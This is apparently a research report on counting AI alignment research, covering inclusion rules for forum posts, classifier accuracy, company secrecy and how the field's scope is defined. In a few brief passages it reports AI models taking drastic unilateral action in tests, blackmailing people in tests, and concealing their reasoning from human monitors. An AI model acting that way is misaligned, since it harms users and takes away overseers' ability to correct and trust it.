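Most forum posts are not research, so a dataset needs a rule for choosing which to include. Accepting everything on the Alignment Forum is simple, but it lets in announcements and leaves out good work posted only on LessWrong. Requiring a minimum karma score can make research output appear to grow when only the readership has grown. If the number of readers doubles, a post that would once have scored 30 may now score 60 and pass a threshold of 50. Karma also measures approval within the community, which is a poor guide to quality if the community is wrong.

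A better rule is to accept a post if it contains a result, method or argument that another researcher could use or dispute. Two people should apply the rule independently to a sample of posts and compare their decisions before anyone applies it to the rest.

An analyst should count a post and the paper that grew out of it as one item, dated from the post, and combine the citations to both. According to a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, some papers on the team's website, Transformer Circuits, have almost no citations to their arXiv versions, presumably because readers cite the website instead. An analyst who looked only at arXiv would conclude that almost nobody used these papers. A post that only announces a paper is not an earlier version of it and should not change the paper's date.

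Formal papers also cite grey literature. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes company blog articles, a "shortform" entry (a brief note posted on a forum) and several forum posts, one of which introduced the term "gradient hacking" in 2019. OpenAlex would probably drop most of these references, but an analyst can recover them by searching the paper's full text for forum identifiers and matching the remaining entries by title.

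For links inside posts, the procedure is:

1. Extract the links from the body of the post, ignoring menus and comments.
2. Convert each address to a forum identifier, arXiv identifier or DOI, so that an abstract page and a PDF of the same paper match.
3. Count each target once per post, and record links to the author's own work separately as self-citations.
4. Keep only the targets that belong to the corpus.

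Suppose a post has 14 links. Three lead to an encyclopedia, three to forum tag pages, two to the same post by someone else, two to the abstract and PDF of one paper, and four to different posts by the author. That makes two citations of other people's work and four self-citations. Adding a link takes seconds, and many links only define a term, so an analyst should report links separately from formal citations.

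If a dataset counts every item equally, a researcher who splits one argument into six posts adds six times as much to the total as a team that spends a year on one paper. Weighting items by word count instead favours wordy writing. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that counting articles favours questions that are easier to write about.

The safest course is to report posts and papers as separate series. An analyst who needs a single total should try several weights. Take a field that produces 100 papers and 200 posts in one year, then 120 papers and 150 posts in the next:

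| Value of one post | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 300 | 270 | Down 10% |
| A third of a paper | 167 | 170 | Up 2% |
| A tenth of a paper | 120 | 135 | Up 13% |

The choice of weight determines whether this field is growing or shrinking, so no single total can settle the matter.

### Company blogs, system cards and institute reports

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex. Many of Anthropic's papers are on arXiv, which OpenAlex mostly covers, so the database may have held some of them without linking them to the company. Strauss and colleagues instead collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts but excluding product promotions and posts that repeated a paper. They did not collect research from Meta's website, so they probably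 undercounted Meta's research.

They also divided credit for joint work. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. This is harder for blog posts, which may not list the authors' employers. An analyst who credits a joint post entirely to the company that hosts it will overstate that company's share.

A company may publish on several websites. Anthropic listed separate sites for its alignment researchers and for the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities when it answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI told the institute that it had launched an Alignment Blog in December to share work in progress. An analyst should mark such launches on any chart of publication counts, because a new blog can raise the count by publishing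 the kind of work that used to stay internal.

System cards, also called model cards, are reports on a model's design and testing that companies publish around its release. Strauss and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute leave them out of their counts of research. This makes sense for a count, since the number of cards depends on how many models a company releases. But some findings appear first in a card. Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card that, in tests where users were doing something seriously wrong, the model sometimes took drastic action, locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and police. An analyst should therefore collect the cards as a separate series and read them for new results.

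Model cards vary in quality and timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Other company pages change after publication. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’* reports that OpenAI said it would keep updating its safety evaluations hub, a page of test results that it calls a "snapshot", not a full account of its safety work. Only saved copies will show what such a page contained on a given date.

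Institute reports often mix research with advice. The *AI Safety Index* contains original survey data alongside grades and recommendations, so an analyst might count the survey as research and ignore the rest.

### What companies withhold or delay

The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in an April 2025 report that the company had made it harder to publish research. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

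According to the blog post *Shifting tides*, DeepMind says that early decisions spare researchers from wasting effort on papers it will not release, and that it still publishes hundreds a year. The report covers AI research in general, so we cannot tell from it how many alignment papers the rules delayed.

Which results companies withhold matters as much as how many. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had withheld work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and other work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If companies do the same with alignment results, the published record will make their methods look more successful than they are, as happened in research on depression genes.

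*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, gathers accounts from current and former staff at three companies. A former OpenAI policy researcher described a growing number of hurdles to publication and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company's Superalignment team, which has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers said staff there can generally publish safety work but do not publish everything, partly because writing it up takes time away from other research.

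The post's author is confident that these companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure of their reasons. The accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and some may be out of date.

Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left because the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. The report concerns economic research, not alignment research, but it is consistent with the policy researcher's account.

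Information about unreleased models has also reached the public through news reports. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some sources said that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. An analyst can record these observations, but cannot count them as research without knowing what the companies tested or how.

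### Whether companies should publish

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety research private. A description of how to bypass a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test less useful. Some alignment methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique and helped make chatbots commercially successful. A company that publishes such a method may help its competitors.

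Bad publicity also deters companies from publishing. One commenter on the LessWrong post complained that Anthropic got bad press for reporting that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, when other companies published nothing comparable. Another replied that Anthropic's own marketing had invited some of the criticism.

The main argument for publishing is that secrecy makes everyone less safe. Researchers elsewhere may spend months repeating an experiment a company has already done, and other companies may build more capable models without the best available safety methods. Outsiders also cannot check unpublished results. This last argument is especially strong for failures, because companies have the most to gain from hiding them and other researchers need to know which methods to avoid.

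*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies could share sensitive work with one another through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. This would reduce duplication without informing attackers, but it would not let independent researchers check the results. The work would also stay out of any public dataset, so a field could improve while its measured output fell.

The post's author thinks that most unpublished safety research stays unpublished for mundane reasons, such as the effort of writing up small results. If so, the missing work is less valuable on average than the published work, and leaving it out distorts a health indicator only to a limited extent. Leaving out a few suppressed failures could distort the indicator much more than leaving out hundreds of minor experiments that nobody wrote up.

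### Estimating what is missing

An analyst can compare the number of researchers at a company with the number of papers it publishes. Suppose a company employs 60 alignment researchers, and public institutes doing similar work publish one paper a year for every two to five researchers. At that rate, the company would publish 12 to 30 papers a year. If it publishes eight, the shortfall is 4 to 22 papers.

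Secrecy is only one possible cause of that shortfall. Some researchers may work on products, some projects fail, and a company may put more people on each paper than an institute does. Headcounts are also hard to get. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety, and of the five that returned its survey, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The institute's list has no safety papers from Z.ai, but the company described the team's job as immediate product safety, so the team may have no unpublished research.

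Some withheld work eventually comes out. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, while training some of its released models. Such grading can teach a model to hide its intentions, although OpenAI found no clear evidence that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

An analyst can log when companies did each piece of work and when they published it. If the date of the work is missing, the age of the models in the experiments gives a clue. If the log shows that companies published nine reports in 2026 on work they had finished in 2024, at least nine finished pieces of research were unpublished at the end of 2025.

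This method gives only a minimum estimate of unpublished work, since some of it is never disclosed. It also makes recent years look more open than they were, because their late disclosures have not happened yet. To compare years fairly, an analyst should count only disclosures made within a fixed period after the work, such as two years.

**Capture-recapture.** Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. An analyst can do the same with two independently compiled lists of research. If the first list has n₁ items, the second has n₂, and m items appear on both, the estimated total is

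N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Take an invented field with 200 papers and 300 forum posts. The analyst does not know these totals and has only two incomplete lists:

| | Papers | Posts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Second list | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| On both lists | 120 | 6 | 126 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 300 | 314 |

Of the 150 papers on the second list, 120 (80%) are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample, the 160 papers on the first list are about 80% of all papers, so the estimated number of papers is 160 divided by 0.8, or 200. The same calculation for posts gives 300. Adding the two estimates gives the correct total of 500.

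The combined column gives only 314, because papers are much more likely than posts to appear on either list. This creates a large overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. An analyst should therefore estimate papers and posts separately. The estimate for posts is still fragile, because it depends on only six matches. Missing two of them would raise the estimate from 300 to 450.

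The lists must also be independent, and lists of alignment research often aren't. The Claude-built database began with a search that included existing lists, and it later used StampyAI's code for forum posts. Comparing it with StampyAI's dataset would therefore produce too many matches and an estimate of the total that is too low. The estimate would be better if two teams searched separately, one through citations and the other through researchers' personal websites.

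Even with perfect lists, the method can estimate only work that had some chance of appearing on them. It can help bound the number of public posts and papers that both searches missed, but not the amount of secret research. If companies in the invented field had another 1,000 internal reports, neither list would contain them, so n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same and the estimate would still be 500.

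## Deciding which papers count as alignment research

After collecting and merging the records, an analyst must decide which are alignment research. Analysts have done this in four ways: compiling a list of papers by hand, searching for keywords, training a classifier on labelled examples, and having a language model read each abstract. The choice can greatly change the result. Estimates of AI safety's share of papers at leading conferences in 2025 range from about 6% to the 12% reported in *Brainrot* (2026), partly because the studies define safety differently.

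### Lists of known papers

A hand-picked canon lists papers that its compilers are confident belong to the field. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, for example, defines AI safety as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems" and lists foundational papers in an appendix. Such a list has high precision but low recall and favours work the compilers already knew.

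In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) built a larger list because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, they could take every paper from two specialist conferences. For safety, they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers named in previous surveys. The list would omit a laboratory founded after those surveys, however much it published, so a corpus like this is a poor guide to growth.

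Following citations outwards from a canon finds less familiar work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a Claude-built database collected this way, and warns that the result is biased towards the 350 or so starting papers. The database keeps all the collected papers, although its author considers most of them insubstantial. That is the right decision for a health indicator, because a corpus of only good papers cannot show a fall in quality.

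A canon is also useful for testing other methods. If a keyword search misses many well-known papers, it probably misses even more obscure ones.

### Keyword queries and the word "interpretability"

A keyword query selects any paper whose title or abstract contains a listed term. It takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but many of the terms have other meanings. "Alignment" can refer to matching up two medical images, and "robust" appears throughout statistics.

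*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tested 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, taken from surveys of the two fields, on 225 hand-labelled papers. The safety terms matched 90.7% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the unrelated ones. The 90.7% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the terms.

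Reading the search results makes it possible to remove irrelevant papers, but it takes more work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word about a stage in a system's life, such as training. Adding 117 papers found by following citations from 11 influential ones gave them 2,783 to screen. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven.

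Stricter queries miss relevant work. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* searched arXiv titles for keywords and added papers linked from the companies' websites. In the comments, a researcher estimated that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model. A study author replied that most of the missing papers had matched neither search.

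Keyword lists also work better on papers from some years than others. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) compared two ways of finding AI papers of every kind. A list of 100 keywords had a precision of 76% and a recall of 43%, while a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels reached 83% and 85%. The keywords worked best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote the list, and steadily worse on earlier ones. An alignment query written in 2026 will probably find a larger share of recent papers than of old ones, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

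A single word can also match papers that aren't alignment research. Roytburg and Miller's list includes "interpretability" on its own. Alignment researchers use the word for studies of what happens inside a model, but researchers in medicine or finance also use it to praise a simple model whose output a doctor or banker can follow.

In a hypothetical example, a set of conferences publishes 250 alignment papers in one year and 500 the next. A query without the word "interpretability" matches 200 papers in the first year, of which 160 are relevant. Adding the word brings in 60 more relevant papers in the first year and 120 in the second, plus 240 irrelevant ones each year.

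| | Year one | Year two | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment papers published | 250 | 500 | 100% |
| Accepted without "interpretability" | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Accepted with "interpretability" | 500 | 760 | 52% |

In year one, adding the word raises recall from 64% to 88% but lowers precision from 80% to 44%. It also halves the apparent growth, because the number of irrelevant papers does not increase over time.

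Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" instead would remove most of the irrelevant papers, but it would miss papers written before the phrase became common. For each search term, an analyst should therefore count the papers that no other term finds and read a sample of them. If most are irrelevant, the term needs narrowing or a second filter.

### ETO's definition of AI safety

A trained classifier learns from examples, so someone has to write a definition and use it to label papers. ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if its main subject is how to make AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use while causing as little unintended harm as possible. If a system's developers have not stated its intended function, ETO infers it, for example by assuming that a self-driving car should not kill people.

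The definition ordinarily includes:

- robustness to hostile, noisy or unfamiliar inputs
- explainability
- specifying rewards and aligning systems with human values and intentions
- unwanted bias in systems or their training data
- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use
- governance, training and interface design that affect how safely people use a system
- putting a specific idea of fairness or ethics into practice
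- systems that interact or coordinate well with people

Alignment research ordinarily excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, most privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and studies of AI research itself. It also excludes work that uses AI to solve safety problems outside AI, such as crime. Public policy papers and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify.

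ETO uses papers on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, to illustrate what counts as alignment research. A paper arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics would probably not count, but a paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would, because it bears directly on how the system behaves. An otherwise unrelated paper does not count just because it ends with a short impact assessment.

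ETO describes the definition as deliberately broad. For alignment, it is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. It includes a paper on noisy camera images, but it excludes research agendas, which would ordinarily rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out five technical problems for the field.

### How ETO built its classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory built the classifier in six steps:

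1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. They chose articles that might be relevant, including some from conferences and workshops related to safety.
2. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
3. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole collection into 15% for developing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
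4. The team wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 looked for words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and 14 checked whether the article belonged to a group of similar articles. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%.
5. Software combined the rules' votes into provisional labels, and ETO trained a statistical model on them. At least one rule applied to 99% of the development articles, and more than five applied on average.
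6. ETO compared the model's decisions with the staff labels in the validation set. Precision was 73.1% and recall 79.8%.

ETO also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for the safety articles. Its macro F1, the average of that score and the F1 score for the other articles, was 82.5%.

The 75% agreement limits how much anyone can conclude from these scores. When two coders disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them has misapplied the definition, so on average each mislabeled at least one article in eight. If each coder labeled 31% of articles as safety at random, they would still agree on about 57% of all articles. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it would be about 0.42, which is moderate by the usual standard.

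If the date-based rules make the classifier more likely to count recent articles as safety research, they will create some of the growth that appears in the results.

### Why these figures cannot simply correct a count

ETO's own figures show that multiplying the number of accepted papers by precision and dividing by recall can give a badly wrong count.

If *s* is the share of labelled validation articles that really are safety research, the classifier correctly accepts 0.798*s*. These make up 73.1% of everything it accepts, so it wrongly accepts 0.798*s* × (1/0.731 − 1), or about 0.294*s*. It wrongly rejects 0.202*s* and correctly rejects the remaining 1 − 1.294*s*.

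Since macro F1 is an average, the score for the other articles must be 2 × 0.825 − 0.763, or 0.887. F1 is twice the correct decisions divided by the same number plus all the errors, so

0.887 = 2(1 − 1.294*s*) / [2(1 − 1.294*s*) + 0.496*s*].

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.31, so about 31% of the validation articles were safety research. The classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others (0.294 × 0.31 / 0.69).

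Of all the AI articles ETO classified, about 3% were flagged as safety research. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an American author, which was 21% of the total and implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. For AI as a whole, ETO gives China 459,932 articles and a 25% share, which implies about 1.84 million.

If it accepts a share *r* of safety articles and a share *f* of the others, the share it flags is

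*q* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Putting in the validation figures gives (0.03 − 0.13) / (0.80 − 0.13), or about −15%, which is impossible for a share of papers. With a false acceptance rate of 13%, the classifier would flag about 240,000 articles even if no safety research existed.

The validation set was unusual because ETO had looked for articles that might be relevant. It contained far more safety research than the AI literature does, and probably far more near misses. A typical AI article, on something like detecting crop disease, is much easier to reject. The real false acceptance rate must be below about 3%, but small differences within that range matter a great deal:

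| Assumed false acceptance rate | Implied safety articles | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 59,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 48,000 | 68% |
| 2% | 25,000 | 35% |

These estimates assume that recall is still 79.8%, which may also be wrong.

Roytburg and Miller's keyword test has a similar problem, since it evidently did not reproduce what happened in the full search. The safety terms accepted 41.3% of the test's 75 unrelated papers, which came from NeurIPS. But the safety and ethics terms together accepted only 12.8% of all 15,407 NeurIPS papers in their collection.

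The remedy is to draw random samples from the papers accepted and rejected as alignment research, label them by hand, and scale the results from each sample up to the group it came from. ETO's public overlay allows this because it marks AI works as safety or not.

Suppose an analyst labels 500 of the 56,000 accepted articles and finds that 350, or 70%, are safety articles. That implies about 39,200 safety articles among those accepted. The analyst then labels 2,000 of the 1,784,000 rejected articles and finds that ten, or 0.5%, are safety articles. That adds about 8,900, for a total of 48,100. Recall is 39,200 out of 48,100, or 81%.

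Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten missed articles, each of which represents 892 others. The 95% confidence interval for the missed total is about 5,000 to 16,000. The analyst can narrow it by sampling more heavily from rejected articles that contain a safety term or that the classifier nearly accepted, as long as each sampled article still counts in proportion to the size of its group.

Trends need the same treatment, with separate samples for each period. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of other papers. Out of 100,000 AI papers, it would flag 1,790 if 1,000 were safety papers and 2,580 if 2,000 were. The count would rise by only 44% when the number of safety papers doubled, even with the same classifier.

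### Language models that read abstracts

A language model can classify papers without a labeled training set. The analyst writes the definition into a prompt, gives the model each title and abstract, and asks for a label. The analyst can then compare several definitions on the same papers by editing the prompt and running the model again.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used this method on 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model sorted them into safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities, then scored how central safety was to each safety paper. The project published its prompts and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check individual decisions. It also acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

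*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) filtered 69,290 papers from ten conferences in two stages. A cheap first pass kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics. The second pass used a longer prompt with worked examples to drop papers that treated these topics only as a side note, and it removed 31% of the safety candidates. The two-stage design cost 81% less than running the long prompt on every paper.

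Silva and Oduro also wrote rules for recurring difficult cases. Interpretability work that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety, while explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics. Attacks on language models count as safety, but attacks on narrow image classifiers count as reliability.

When a language model classifies papers, the results depend largely on its prompt. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety by filtering keyword results with a language model. Only 27.3% met the *Whose Safety?* definition. Another 31.0% fell under reliability, because Roytburg and Miller's prompt includes robustness in safety. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where 81.1% of one study's ethics papers also counted as ethics in the other.

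To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran the same prompts on a sample with a second model from a different company. After weighting by class size, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time (kappa 0.89). They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper (kappa 0.46). A human reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed, so errors that both models made went unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of accepted and rejected papers would also catch those errors.

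Published agreement figures need checking too. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators who agreed on 111 of 120 papers. This appears to be the plain agreement rate, since 111/120 is exactly 0.925, and Cohen's kappa should also correct for agreement by chance.

The method is hard to repeat because Silva and Oduro used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs, and because companies replace their models. An analyst should publish the exact model version, the prompt and every label, so that others can reuse the labels even if they cannot reproduce them.

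### The dispute over scope

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the field, so better classifiers will not settle the question. In their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad scope. They say that tying AI safety to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, excludes people who work on safety for other reasons and misleads the public about the field. They add that it may lead people who doubt predictions of such a catastrophe to resist safety measures. They see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in areas such as aviation.

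In support, they report that noisy or unusual data was the most common risk in their 383 papers. This is partly because they searched for the word "robust", which often appears in papers on noisy data. Still, they kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI, so many researchers outside the existential-risk tradition do present their work as safety research.

Silva and Oduro object to the narrow scope because it determines whose harm counts. Only 11% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the prompt put most work on social bias under ethics, which partly explains this pattern. But in a separate check of 254 papers on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters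 for toxic language, disadvantage speakers of African American English.

One argument for a narrow scope is the size of the risk. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a system far more capable than people could be catastrophic unless researchers solved alignment first. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence is a more serious threat than bias. A narrow scope is also more practical, because a funder who wants to know whether researchers are getting better at controlling advanced systems will learn little from a total made up mostly of work on credit scoring and noisy images.

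Some researchers would define alignment research even more narrowly. A commenter on the Claude-built database distinguishes "local" alignment of existing systems from alignment that would hold for an overwhelming superintelligence, and warns against confusing the two.

Each side also criticises the other's priorities. According to Roytburg and Miller, critics of safety research say that speculative risks draw money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Critics of ethics research say that its recommendations are often too vague for engineers to build into a system.

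The two groups mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study found that 95% of papers did not engage substantively with the other field. Whether ethics papers count as alignment research therefore affects citation indicators as well as totals. An ethics paper's citation of an alignment result counts as outside use only if ethics is treated as a separate field.

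A method that makes a model more accurate also makes it fail less often, so researchers can present almost any capability improvement as a safety advance. Critics call this "safetywashing". If the safety label helps papers attract attention or funding, researchers will relabel the same work and the field will appear to grow.

Silva and Oduro put general reliability in a separate class so that gains in reliability aren't counted as safety. ETO excludes general improvements in accuracy and counts an emphasis on benchmark gains against a paper. Neither approach can fully solve the problem, because a classifier can use only the authors' description of their work, not their motives. An analyst can at least remove words such as "safe" and "aligned" from an abstract and classify it again. If the label changes, a person should read the paper.

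### Narrow, middle and broad rules

An analyst can avoid taking sides by reporting every result under three rules, each of which includes everything in the one before:

- **Narrow:** the paper's main aim is to stop advanced AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend, or to detect it when they do. This covers deception, resistance to shutdown, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.
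- **Middle:** the paper's main aim is to make any AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is alignment research as defined earlier.
- **Broad:** the paper fits ETO's definition of AI safety, which adds robustness, explainability and bias.

Three papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list as influential show where the rules differ:

| Paper's subject | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
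| Whether a goal-driven agent would accept correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training language models to follow instructions using human feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing classifiers on corrupted inputs | No | No | Yes |

The paper on accepting correction is about a central alignment problem, but it is theoretical, and ETO's guidelines might exclude it if it mainly reframes a problem. It stays in the broad corpus because that corpus includes everything in the narrower ones.

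The instruction-following paper aims to make models do what users want, so it meets the middle rule. It fails the narrow rule because it does not focus on the dangers of advanced systems. Someone worried about relabelling might call it capability research, since models that follow instructions are also more useful as products.

The test on corrupted inputs measures how reliably a classifier gives the right answer when its data is damaged. It doesn't measure what the system is trying to do.

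Whether to count interpretability needs an explicit decision because it made up 35% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 28% of those in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* A reasonable choice is to accept an interpretability paper under the middle rule if its aim is to find out what a model is pursuing or how it reasons, and only under the broad rule if its aim is to explain a model's decisions to the people they affect. The analyst should publish each total both with and without interpretability papers.

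As with forum posts, two people should first label a sample of papers under all three rules. They should then rewrite any rule that caused repeated disagreements and test the new wording on fresh papers. When using a language model, it helps to ask separate questions about a paper's main aim, the kind of system and the kind of harm, so that the analyst can adjust a rule without having the model reread every abstract.

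Each rule also needs its own correction for errors. Papers that meet the narrow rule are the rarest, so even a low false acceptance rate can leave the narrow corpus with many papers that do not belong. If 0.5% of papers meet the narrow rule, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, only 29% of the papers it accepts will meet the rule.

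## What existing maps of AI safety research have found

Maps of AI safety research vary greatly in size. The largest is ETO's *Research Almanac*, a website of research statistics last updated in August 2026. The smallest is *What holds AI safety together?*, a co-author network that social science doctoral students at Columbia University built from 200 hand-picked papers. Others count conference papers, compare companies with universities, or group papers by citation. Another is a keyword search of arXiv that counts each paper once, even if it matches several phrases.

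| Map | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | English-language articles that a classifier accepts under a broad definition | About 56,000 articles |
| CSET | To 2021 | Eight groups of papers linked by citations | 15,197 papers |
| arXiv keyword search | 2021–2025 | Preprints with a safety phrase in the title or abstract | 351 in 2021, 3,813 in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Papers from 12 conferences, selected by keywords and then a language model | 2,874 safety papers out of 102,329 |
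| Count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Accepted papers that a language model places in a narrow safety class | 2,328 out of 55,794; 9 in 2019, 999 in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Papers from ten conferences, under a similar narrow definition | 2,182 out of 69,290; 34 in 2020, 1,282 in 2025 |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities | 1,178 out of 9,439 generative AI papers |
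| *What holds AI safety together?* | 2015–2025 | Papers that practitioners treat as central | 200 papers by 1,815 authors |

The total for ETO is inferred from the American share of its articles, and the Chinese figures agree with it. China's 6,772 articles are 12% of the total, which implies about 56,400 articles. ETO rounds the shares, so the figures for the ten listed countries fit any total between about 55,000 and 57,500. Classifier errors could put the true number well outside that range.

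### Why the totals differ

ETO's map includes about 56,000 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 96 times as many as the 585 in the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers. Most of the difference is because ETO's classifier covered about 1.84 million AI articles, 58 times as many as the 31,566 papers the three conferences accepted in those years. The rest comes from safety's larger share of the articles in ETO's count (3.0%) than of the conference papers (1.9%).

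This calculation probably understates how much the definition matters, because ETO covers AI in every discipline, including fields where few people study safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles that apply AI to medicine, about a tenth of all its AI articles. Such articles lower safety's share of AI research, which partly hides the effect of a broad definition.

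Two maps can also produce similar estimates of the field's size while including different papers. Safety papers make up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection and 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's, but most of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety fell outside Silva and Oduro's definition.

All the yearly series rise, but at very different rates. The broad count in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* grew 312%, or slightly more than fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. Between 2021 and 2025, the arXiv search count grew 11-fold and the three-conference count grew 24-fold. Silva and Oduro's count grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025.

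Growth is faster under the narrow definitions partly because they cover research on highly capable systems, and there were few such systems to study in 2020. Work from that year on robots or image classifiers can count as safety research under ETO's definition but not under the narrow ones. The growth figures are also sensitive to missed papers because the starting counts are tiny. If the three-conference count missed nine safety papers in 2019, the true rise to 2026 would be 56-fold instead of 111-fold.

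Whether safety is growing as a share of AI research also depends on the definition. Under the broad definition, safety was about 2% of AI research in both ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, and its successor, which covers 2018 to 2023. It therefore roughly kept pace with a growing field. At the three conferences, the narrow class rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

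Silva and Oduro found that safety made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, close to the three-conference count's 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%. This agreement is limited confirmation because both studies used DeepSeek models, sorted papers into nearly identical classes and covered the same three conferences. A flaw in the classes or a systematic error by the models would affect both.

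The arXiv search is a more independent check because it matches phrases instead of relying on a language model's judgement. Like other keyword searches, it probably misses more papers from the early years, before researchers adopted today's phrases. Its compiler also ran separate searches for individual topics, and adding up their results would count many papers several times. Removing "interpretability" as a standalone term from one topic search cut its results severalfold.

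### What the papers study

The two narrow conference counts break safety research down in similar ways:

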